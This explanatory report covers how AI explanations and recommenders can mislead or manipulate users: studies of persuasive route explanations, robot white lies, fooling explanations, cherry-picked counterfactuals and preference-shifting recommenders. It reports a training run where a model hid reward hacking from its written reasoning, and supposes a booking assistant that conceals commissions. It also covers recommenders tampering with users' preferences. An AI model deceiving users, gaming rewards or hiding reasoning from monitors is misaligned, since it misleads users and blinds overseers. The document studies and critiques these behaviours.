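*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how far satisfying explanations can lead people from what they would otherwise choose. In the scenario, a shop owner pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. Fifty participants chose a route on a map that gave each route's travel time, then saw an AI recommendation, typically for a longer route, and chose again. Forty-four changed their minds at least once.

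The style of explanation made a large difference. One system gave long, truthful explanations of general matters such as traffic signals and topography, and another compared its route only with slower ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, against 15% for a system that explained formulas for travel time and 18% for one that flattered the participant's "discerning taste". A system that also recommended the wrong route, but listed the routes in a table by speed with no explanation, changed their choices 10.7% of the time.

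Participants received a flat £5 and didn't have to drive, so choosing a slower route had no consequences for them. That probably inflated all the figures, but it doesn't explain the gap between the table and the two most persuasive systems, which were also the two that most participants wanted in their own cars.

### White lies in a rescue team

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked the public about several ways of misleading a teammate. They published the study again as *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019). They paid 147 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to imagine searching a damaged building for victims after an earthquake. Lies are easier to defend in this setting because everyone in the building wants the same thing. Of the participants, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 48 imagined misleading a robot, and 50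 judged a robot that misled a human. All of them rated, on a five-point scale, whether each act was fine.

| Act | Response |
|---|---|
| Falsely reporting that an area has already been searched, so that the teammate goes elsewhere | Split between agreement and disagreement in all three groups, even if the teammate would find out |
| Falsely saying that a door is blocked, instead of listing every pile of rubble | Mostly favourable, with about 60% approval if the teammate was a robot; if the teammate would find out, only that group stayed favourable |
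| Giving a true reason that played no part in the planning | With a human teammate, over half approved and 15% objected; approval was higher in both groups with a robot |
| Blocking the teammate's path, so that they take a longer route and open a door the participant needs | Ambivalent with a human teammate, about 60% approval if the teammate was a robot; lower if the teammate would find out |

Across all the acts, people judged a robot misleading a human much as they judged doing so themselves. Their judgments were about 10 percentage points more favourable when the one misled was a robot. Answers clustered at both ends of the scale, so people were divided.

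The study probably overstates how much lying people would tolerate. The statements participants rated included the lie's benefit, for example that it "achieves greater teaming performance", so participants didn't have to judge whether the lie would work. They also didn't imagine being the person misled. The most relevant result for a deployer may be that approval of the white lie largely disappeared, except toward robots, once the teammate was likely to discover it.

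### The case for permitting some lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati defend some lies on the grounds that communication is limited. In an emergency, a full account of the rubble takes time that a rescuer could use to help victims, and a short false one leads to the same correct route. A system with better sensors may also know more than its human teammates and calculate faster. It is hard to insist on the truth when a lie does the listener no harm and may save a life.

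The argument for deceiving people for their own good is very old in medicine. The Hippocratic text *Decorum* advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, because many have got worse after learning their condition. The modern defence of placebos is narrower, allowing them only if the condition is known to respond well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription.

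Medicine also provides objections to deception. Placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and each exposed deception weakens that trust. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm. Doctors and patients have become less supportive of deceiving patients, and courts have tended to side with patients who were not told enough to consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court found a surgeon at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that they would have refused the operation.

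Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid such lies or get users to agree beforehand that the system may deceive them for the greater good. But a user who has agreed to this has a reason to doubt every explanation.

Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that the system may be wrong about the situation, because of a faulty sensor or a change in the building. A lie would then send people the wrong way and leave them without the facts they need to notice the error. The researchers expect people to be much more critical of a system that lied than of one that made an honest mistake.

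### Who decides that a lie is kind

Both members of the rescue team wanted to find the victims, so they can agree afterwards on whether a lie helped. The defence of white lies depends on that shared goal. A booking site has no such goal unless the deployer specifies one, and the deployer can specify one that favours itself.

Suppose the deployer lets its software tell lies that raise the combined benefit to the user and the deployer. Falsely saying that the cheap flight has sold out costs the user $700 and earns the deployer $130, so the rule forbids the lie if their dollars count equally. If the deployer values a dollar of its own revenue at more than about 5.4 of the user's dollars, the rule permits it. The deployer could also keep the equal weights and add a benefit that nobody can check, such as sparing the user a tiring comparison. Either way, the software would classify the statement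 as a white lie.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati recognise that commercial devices are likely to maximise their makers' profits, and say it is unclear how to guarantee that users' values are preserved. But they treat this problem as separate from lying for the greater good, which arises even when a team has defined its goals precisely. The two problems are hard to separate when a deployer has a sponsor, because the company that profits from the lie also defines the good that the lie is supposed to serve. Patients expect treatment to aim at their recovery, even though doctors can also have financial interests. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that people and machines generally lack such an understanding.

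*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* considers negotiation and makes the answer depend on whether the speaker has invited the listener's trust, rather than on whether the lie does good. A haggler who bluffs about the highest price they will pay may not have invited trust, because both sides expect bluffing, but a booking assistant that offers to find the best flight has invited it. This test also has difficulties, since expectations differ between cultures and people may not expect the same honesty from a program as from a person. But outsiders can see what an assistant promised its users, whereas only the deployer chooses how to weigh $130 against $700.

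## How explanations of recommendations and model outputs mislead

Most recommenders have no list of facts to check an explanation against. They calculate scores from a very large number of learned weights, and somebody has to turn that calculation into a sentence for the user.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites a list of seven purposes that explanations can serve, including making the system's reasoning clear, helping users choose well and persuading them to consider an item. These purposes can conflict, since the most persuasive explanation may reveal little about the system and lead to a worse choice. Some of the research the paper reviews found that users trusted a system and felt it was transparent without consulting its explanations, as long as they knew explanations were available.

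### Promoting an item or informing the user

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, distinguished explanations that promote an item from explanations that help the user judge it. The difference is measurable if the user rates the item twice, first after reading only the explanation and again after trying the item:

promotion = (rating after the explanation) − (rating after trying the item)

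An explanation promotes an item if the user rates the item higher after seeing the explanation than after trying it, and informs the user if the two ratings match.

Suppose the booking assistant recommends the $1,300 flight for its "attentive crew". A user who reads this expects to rate the flight 5 out of 5 but rates it 3 after taking it, so the promotion is 2. If the assistant had described "a standard economy cabin with one stop", the user might have expected to rate it 3, and the promotion would have been 0.

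An average over many users can hide errors. If an explanation leads one user to expect a 5 and another to expect a 1, and both give the flight a 3, the average promotion is zero although the explanation misinformed both users. A tester therefore also needs to look at the difference between each user's expected and later ratings. The rating given after the flight may also be unreliable, because a passenger who has read about an attentive crew may be more likely to notice when the crew is kind.

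A bigger limitation is that the user rates only the item they tried. If a user expects to rate the expensive flight a 4 and then does, the explanation counts as informative by this measure, even though the user paid $700 more than necessary. The measure also does not test whether the stated reason had anything to do with the recommendation.

### Matching a model's outputs while hiding what drives them

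Engineers often explain a complicated model by building a simple one, such as a short list of if-then rules, that gives nearly the same outputs. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models' outputs match.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation gives the real cause. Suppose every airline that pays the booking site a commission also serves hot meals, and no other airline does. If the site recommends only flights that earn it a commission, the explanation "we recommend flights with a hot meal" has a fidelity of 100%. An auditor couldn't refute it from past recommendations. To separate the two causes, the auditor would have to change which airlines pay a commission while keeping the meals the same.

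Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the general point with a similar example, in which two features always have the same value. The model uses a feature that users object to, and the explanation uses its twin. They call the model being explained B, for black box, and the explanation E. If L(E, B) is the average error E makes in imitating B, the fidelity of E is 1 − L(E, B). They then define two yes-or-no quantities:

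- O(E) is 1 if a user who sees E would trust B, and 0 otherwise.
- O\*(B) is 1 if B is actually trustworthy, and 0 otherwise.

An explanation is misleading if O(E) ≠ O\*(B). The definition doesn't mention intent, so an honest mistake can count. An explanation that makes people distrust a good model can also count.

Exact twins are rare, but a misleading explanation needs only a close substitute. A postcode, for example, often reveals a person's race. Lakkaraju and Bastani call a model or explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want to see and leaves out the ones they object to. If B is not acceptable, they prove that an acceptable explanation of it will probably mislead users whenever

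L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation of any kind, and ε_R is the error of the best acceptable model in imitating B. ε_A is the extra error from making the explanation of that model acceptable too, and ε₊ is the largest error users will tolerate. If the first three errors are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left-hand side is 3.5%, so users who are satisfied with 95% fidelity would accept the misleading explanation.

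Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on people using bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. They had records of about 32,000 defendants and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

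Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that instead used race and gender, and neither of the two features from the defendant's record. They made it simple enough to read so they could find out what people thought of the model itself. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
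|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is probably one person, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from 10% to 70% is harder to dismiss, especially as the students' written comments also showed that they were looking for race and gender. A warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, did not prevent the jump. However, the question was hypothetical, and the students were reading a page of rules, which is quite different from a friendly sentence from a chatbot.

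Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people judge a model better when they choose the question. This requires knowing what to ask, and a traveller who doesn't know that commissions exist can't ask about them.

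### Several true explanations of one decision

In the bail study, the misleading explanation named features that the model did not use. A company can also mislead people with correct explanations, because a single decision usually has many of them.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran several programs that produce such explanations on one refused loan application from an Australian dataset. One program changed only the applicant's entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, from 0 to 24, and a third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. Researchers call such differences between explanations of the same decision the disagreement problem.

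Better software would not remove the disagreement between explanations. Goethals and colleagues cite an argument by Bordt and colleagues (2022) that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision. Counterfactual programs disagree because each defines a small change differently. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score how much each feature contributed to a decision, disagree because there is no unique mathematical way to divide up the credit.

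A provider who wants a convenient explanation can switch to another explanation method, adjust the settings of the same method, or, if the method gives different answers each time it runs, rerun it until a suitable one appears. Goethals and colleagues stress that the explanation the user receives is still technically correct.

The booking site has the same freedom to choose among true explanations. Its recommender picks the expensive flight because the expected commission is $26, while the cheap flight would earn the site nothing. Since half of users would buy the cheap flight if the assistant put it first, a commission of more than $52 from its airline would have reversed the recommendation. The site could truthfully say "We would have suggested the $600 flight if this one had sold out" or "We would have suggested the $600 flight if its airline had paid us $53". Each explanation changes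 only one fact, but a deployer is unlikely to choose the second.

Whether the variety of explanations does harm depends on who chooses among them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a data scientist looking for faults in their own company's model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination. In a cooperative setting, extra explanations provide more clues. Even a refused borrower can benefit if the bank provides several explanations to compare.

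*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for abuse of explanations. The provider has a set of available explanations and a utility function that ranks them, for instance by how few features they change. The explanation the provider gives is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first.

The difficulty is that the provider can choose the ranking after seeing the explanations. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. Two of the five available explanations are:

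| She would have got the loan if she had been | Features changed | Distance from her actual details |
|---|---|---|
| A man earning €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Aged 31, in a permanent job and earning €26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |

The bank will choose the first explanation if it prefers to change as few features as possible, and that explanation shows that the bank uses gender. It will choose the second if it prefers the shortest distance after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. Both criteria are standard. A bank that normally counts features can say that it measures distance, and an auditor who repeats the distance calculation will get the same answer as the bank.

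Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picked explanations, even with full access to the explanation procedure. Explanations given in good faith vary so much that deliberate selection often has no distinguishable effect. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on later detection. For example, if a bank had to fix its criterion for selecting explanations before anyone applied for a loan, it could not choose the criterion case by case, although it could still fix one that tends to suit it.

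### Supplying a story for facts the user already knows

An adviser can also mislead someone without selecting or withholding any facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who tell people how to interpret data that everyone can see. For example, a buyer may already know that local house prices are high, and an estate agent may tell them this is "because of the schools".

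In their theory, a "model" is a story about how the facts came about. Formally, it gives the probability of the observed history h in each possible state of the world ω. The listener starts with beliefs μ₀ about those states and prefers story m to story m′ if it makes the history more likely:

∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω) ≥ ∫ π_m′(h | ω) dμ₀(ω)

The left-hand side is the fit of story m, which is the probability of the history under that story, averaged over the listener's prior beliefs.

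Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know whether the sixth will succeed. Before looking at the record, the investor considers every success rate θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In truth, the same rate applies to all the start-ups, but the entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count.

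| Story | Fit with the record | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate throughout | ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7% | 4/7, or 57% |
| A new rate after the second start-up | ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/12, or 8.3% | 4/5, or 80% |

The false story fits five times as well as the true one, so the investor adopts it. Part of this advantage comes from the entrepreneur choosing where to place the change after seeing the record. A more careful investor could average the fit over all four points where the rate might have changed, which gives 3.8%. That is still better than the true story's fit, but only by a factor of about 2.3.

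A booking assistant could tell the same story about a sponsoring airline whose last five flights were two late, then three on time. It would only have to say that the airline has reorganised its ground staff and that the older flights no longer matter. A user who checked the record would find all five flights as described.

Such stories have limited power to persuade, because the better a story explains the facts, the less surprising they become, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of someone who claims that a single successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James. The claim fits the facts badly, because free throws often go in and players like James are extremely rare.

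More data doesn't necessarily protect the listener. A long, random record contains more points where something might have changed, and the true explanation, that much of the record was luck, fits any particular record poorly. A watchdog who tells people the truth can therefore lose to a persuader whose explanation fits better. But in the theory, competition between persuaders pushes them toward explanations that fit the data too well, which leave listeners believing roughly what they believed before, however informative the data was.

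The theory assumes that listeners can't think of stories themselves and don't discount stories from people with something to sell. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if listeners demand a better fit from a biased source. The first assumption seems more doubtful for a traveller who can ask a second chatbot to interpret the same five flights. But chatbots also help the persuader because, unlike a newspaper advertisement, they can send each listener a private message. In the theory, private messages work better for the persuader because people with different beliefs find different stories convincing.

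### Explanations that steer people toward greener products

Using explanations to steer people seems less objectionable when it steers them toward products that are better for the environment. In two experiments published in July 2026, Halimeh and colleagues asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel. Participants stated their preferences, a recommender found matching products, and a language model then wrote an explanation for each product.

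Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The basic kind discussed only their preferences. Another added plain information about sustainability. The other two presented that information persuasively, one by framing it (wording the same facts so that people weigh them differently) and the other by appealing to what other people do.

Compared with the basic explanation, plain information had essentially no effect on choices, while framing and the appeal to other people significantly raised the share of sustainable choices, to 69% and 67% respectively. The effect appeared both for coffee, which people buy without much thought, and for hotels, which they consider more carefully. The two persuasive versions also made the decision easier, and people were no less satisfied with what they chose.

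The plain information improved participants' opinion of the explanations but had no effect on what they picked. A company that measured only users' opinions of its explanations would have concluded that plain disclosure worked.

Halimeh and colleagues argue that the explanations preserve autonomy because they change only what users read about each option, and every option remains available. They also checked the texts for factual accuracy, using human reviewers and, again, language models. That makes the method more defensible than falsely claiming that a plane has only one seat left. But it is still unclear whether users had a better reason to choose the greener coffee, since the facts about sustainability alone did not change their choices.

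One defence of the wording is that it reminds people of something they already value, because they often care about the environment but overlook it when choosing coffee. People were just as satisfied afterwards, which gives this some support. But the shift held after the analysis controlled for how much each participant cared about nature, which suggests that the wording did more than remind people who already cared. Asking people again after they had drunk the coffee or stayed at the hotel would help distinguish a useful reminder from promotion.

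A deployer could also use these techniques for other causes, for example by keeping the same instructions to the language model and replacing the sustainability information with facts about a sponsor's hotels. Because the model writes each explanation, doing this for every user and every product would cost little. The effect might be smaller, because fewer people want to support a sponsor than want to protect the environment.

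### When the explanation is the model's own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a better explanation than the others because the model produces it while working out the answer rather than afterwards. An auditor who finds "the $1,300 flight pays us commission" in the booking assistant's reasoning has learned something the reply would probably not reveal.

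A model's written reasoning is useful only while the model has no incentive to leave things out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google looked at how the model wrote about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

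During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while those that appeared in it would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, so it had lost much of its value as evidence but kept some.

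The direct pressure, rather than practice at taking shortcuts, seems to have made the model write less about them. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning. The run was small and the model was not part of any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Google says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and it urges other companies to keep reasoning transparent. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, thezvi doubts that companies have so far put enough pressure on written reasoning to do much damage, but thinks other factors, possibly including indirect pressure, are making it harder to monitor.

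A deployer could cause the same problem while trying to behave well. Suppose it notices that its booking assistant keeps mentioning commissions in its reasoning, and trains the assistant with a penalty for every mention. If training still rewards sales of the expensive flight, the assistant can avoid the penalty by recommending the cheap flight or by recommending the expensive one without mentioning the commission, but only the second option also earns the reward.

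## When a recommender changes what its users want

A misleading explanation changes what a user believes about an item. Repeated recommendations can also change what the user wants. A change in wants caused by a system's outputs is called a preference shift. For example, a listener may come to like a song because the radio keeps playing it. When a recommender shifts a user's preferences, a high click rate is poor evidence that it has served the user well.

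### Ten posts about travel

Suppose the booking site adds a feed that shows one post at a time, about either budget trips or luxury trips. At first, a user clicks on 50% of budget posts and 20% of luxury posts. The user's interest in budget trips never changes, but each luxury post raises their interest in luxury trips by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. The recommender earns one point per click.

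| Posts shown so far | Expected clicks, budget only | Expected clicks, luxury only | Chance of a click on the latest luxury post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 90% |

A recommender that maximises only the next click always shows a budget post, because the user has a 50% chance of clicking on it and only a 20% chance of clicking on a luxury post. One that maximises clicks over ten posts shows luxury from the start. It gets 0.3 fewer clicks on the first post, catches up by the seventh and ends with 1.2 more clicks in total. The early luxury posts make the user more likely to click on later ones. The user also becomes easier to predict, since a guess that they will click is now wrong one time in ten instead of one time in two.

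The next-click recommender isn't rewarded for changing a user's interests, but it can still change them by accident. If the site runs a promotion of four luxury posts, the user's interest in luxury rises to 60%. Luxury posts are then more likely to get a click, so the recommender shows nothing else, and the user's interest rises to 90%. This is the same result as with a recommender that is rewarded for the change.

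### Selection can undo short-sightedness

Keeping a recommender short-sighted is hard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A recommender can do this by changing people's interests, or by driving away the people whose clicks it predicts badly. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it. Rewarding only the next click hides the incentive to change users without removing it.

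The incentive can return through the way engineers choose between systems. In population-based training, many copies of a system learn in parallel, and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy may learn only from immediate reward, but this selection favours copies whose past behaviour has made their present task easier.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate. Ordinary learners almost never did, but learners under population-based training often did when the population was large. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without population-based training, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

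They then simulated a news site where readers become more interested in any topic they see, and return more often if they like it. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The result shows that selection can exploit malleable readers even when no single recommender plans ahead, but it doesn't show how malleable real readers are, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. A company that tries several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting in much the same way.

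Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets any benefit from the first one's actions. This worked in a small game but not on a simulated news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that do plan ahead. They call tampering "learnable" if the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. A recommender "exploits" tampering if it sometimes makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change the user's preferences. The ten-post recommender does this, because it would have shown only budget posts if luxury posts had no effect on the user.

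In one simulation, a Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The simulation was built on the assumption, drawn from research into social media, that partisans who see an article from the other side become more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions. It spent the second quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to polarise them.

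The tampering added very little reward. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar amount. A company could have avoided tampering and lost almost no clicks. Training still produced it every time, because Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, however small its advantage.

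The definition does not require the change to be bad, so it could also cover the system that puts maths exercises in an order meant to change what students believe.

### Forecasting a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a new recommender, companies predict how it would change its users. The method starts from ordinary logs of the lists of items each user saw and the item they chose from each list.

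A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. A formula called the choice model then turns those preferences into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. In their model, the chance of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the list) × e^(β × fit)

where "fit" is how well x matches the user's preferences, and β is how consistently the user picks the items that fit best. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a list, draw a simulated choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat.

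They also needed a standard for judging the predicted shifts. Ideally, they would compare them with how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and take it in. No such people exist, so the researchers substituted users of a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They measured the distance between a recommender's effects and a trusted path of preferences as

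D = Σₜ E[r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, sₜ)]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's actual preferences at that step, sₜ is the user's preferences on the trusted path, and r is how engaging the item is under a given set of preferences. E averages over chance, and Σₜ sums over the steps. The distance is large if users enjoy their choices only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

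In the travel feed, ten luxury posts get 6.2 clicks from the user they have changed. The same user with their original preferences would give them 2.0, so the distance from the original preferences is 4.2 clicks. A random feed would show luxury half the time and raise the user's interest in it by about 5 points per post. A user whose interest grew at that rate would give the same ten posts about 4.2 clicks, so the distance from the natural shift is about 2 clicks.

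Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised recommender to maximise the sum of engagement under the actual, original and natural preferences. Ten luxury posts score 6.2 + 2.0 + 4.2 = 12.4 on this objective, while ten budget posts score 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The recommender therefore shows budget posts.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Most users started near 130°. They chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table gives average totals over a session.

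| Recommender | Engagement | Same items under original preferences | Same items under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and herded users into one narrow region, where they chose items their original selves would not have valued at all. The next-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty prevented most of the herding but also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but for the long-term recommender it was about 30%, which would be significant for a company that depends on engagement.

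To get these figures, the researchers trained and measured the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have only a model learned from its logs. When the researchers relied on such a model, the penalised recommender still scored far above the unpenalised one. However, the estimated sum for the unpenalised one was 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, which made the most harmful system look much better than it was. The choice model is another weak point, because someone has to specify it in advance and nobody can observe real preferences to check it. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive.

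### Removing the reward for changing the user

A designer can remove the system's incentive to cause shifts instead of penalising them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of a person's state, such as their political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A path-specific objective, the method that Sahbane and colleagues tried against deception, counts only the reward that an action produces other than through its effect on the delicate state. To calculate this, the designer works out what each action would earn if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

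Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent values the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

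In the travel feed, the default could be that the user's interests stay as they are now. Ten luxury posts are then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 clicks and ten budget posts are worth 5, so the recommender shows budget posts. If the user returns from a holiday with a 70% interest in luxury, it switches to luxury posts. Everitt and colleagues use a separate model of users' original preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who takes up politics would then go on seeing little of it. Using current interests partly answers that objection. But the recommender also treats shifts it caused by accident as the new starting point, so after the four-post promotion it would show luxury posts, just as the next-click recommender did.

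Farquhar and colleagues tried three kinds of default on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, which protected readers' interests but still let the recommender earn loyalty through good service. All three slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show people their favourite topics.

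Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability is hard to prove, but suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people already cope with influences from many directions. Designers also need a simulator or further assumptions when the system acts over more than one step, because experiments alone can't then establish how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate state.

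### Compared with what?

Penalties and path-specific objectives both need a baseline, an account of how the user would have changed otherwise. If the baseline is the user's original preferences, every new interest counts as a departure, including a child's growing taste for harder books. Using the random recommender as the baseline allows for change, but that recommender also influences the user. In the travel feed, it raises the user's interest in luxury from 20% to about 65% by the tenth post.

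A deployer can also move this baseline by changing what it stocks. Suppose sponsors supply so many posts that 80% of the site's stock is about luxury. A random feed then raises interest in luxury almost as fast as the all-luxury feed does, so the distance between the two falls from about 2 to about 0.7, even though the all-luxury feed hasn't changed. Removing the recommender doesn't provide a neutral baseline either, because a chronological feed favours whoever posts most.

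A company also cannot find unaffected users by running an experiment on its own site. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that such experiments usually give the new model to a small group while the old one serves everyone else. The old model has already shaped users' behaviour, the popularity of items and the data that future models learn from.

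Even a perfect baseline would not show whether a recommender had learned what users already liked or manipulated them into liking it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and the effects on engagement lasted for weeks after the clips stopped. They argue that users already liked celebrity videos, that the recommender had been showing them too few, and that it learned from their response to the clips to show more. But viewing might have risen in much the same way if the clips had created the taste.

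### Which version of the user decides?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the fact that a person's standard for judging outcomes can itself change. They replace the usual fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in. The designer must then choose which state of mind judges the system. Four of their eight candidate objectives give these scores for the travel feed:

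| Who judges the posts | Ten luxury posts | Ten budget posts |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| The user at the end | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| The user at the start | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The user as a random feed would have changed them | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Recommenders that maximise clicks over many steps use the first standard. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the second, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The second standard gives a stronger incentive to change people, so in the travel feed, luxury beats budget from the fourth post instead of the eighth.

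Even a system that serves the preferences a user started with can harm him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that helped him achieve that ambition would make him miserable. Similarly, if a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, serving those preferences keeps him one.

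Shortening the planning period doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every version of the user that the system could produce would consider it at least as good as inaction. Suppose the first conspiracy post Bob sees is worth −100 to him but converts him, so that each later one is worth +100. A recommender that adds up his reactions as they happen will show him conspiracy posts if it has at least three to show, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. The cautious objective forbids this, but it also forbids any help that one possible version of Bob would consider worse than inaction. Carroll and colleagues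 conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or risks making the system too cautious to be useful.

They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our judgement. If the posts are about running, which Bob hates until he takes it up, many people would approve of converting him. The two cases cannot be distinguished by a formula that uses only the numbers, so a designer also needs to know how the change came about and whether Bob would have agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models should include what people want their own preferences to become, which would let someone who wants to become a runner ask to be influenced that way.

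### Chatbots trained on approval

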